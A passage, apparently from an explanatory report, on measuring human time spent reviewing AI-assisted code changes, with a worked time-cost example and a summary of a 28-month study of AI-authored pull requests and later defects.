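| Repairing defects found later | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** |

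If the team went from 10 changes a week to 20, its human time per change would fall by 40%, but its total human time would rise from 1,000 minutes to 1,200. The share of that time spent watching, testing and reviewing would rise from a fifth to half.

The row for later defects is needed because the total alone can mislead. If the team cut testing and reviewing to five minutes and then spent 30 minutes on later repairs, the total would still be 60, but customers like Mrs O'Brien would be finding the faults instead of the reviewers. The defects would also need to be rated for seriousness, and the follow-up would have to be long enough to catch rare faults.

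He and colleagues come closest to this design. They followed the same developers for 28 months, sorted the changes by type, and looked for signs of problems after the merge. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers had no record of how much time people spent, no rating of risk, and no data on defects that nobody had traced to a change. Companies could measure the time, but developers who knew that their reviewing time counted might leave a diff open without reading it.
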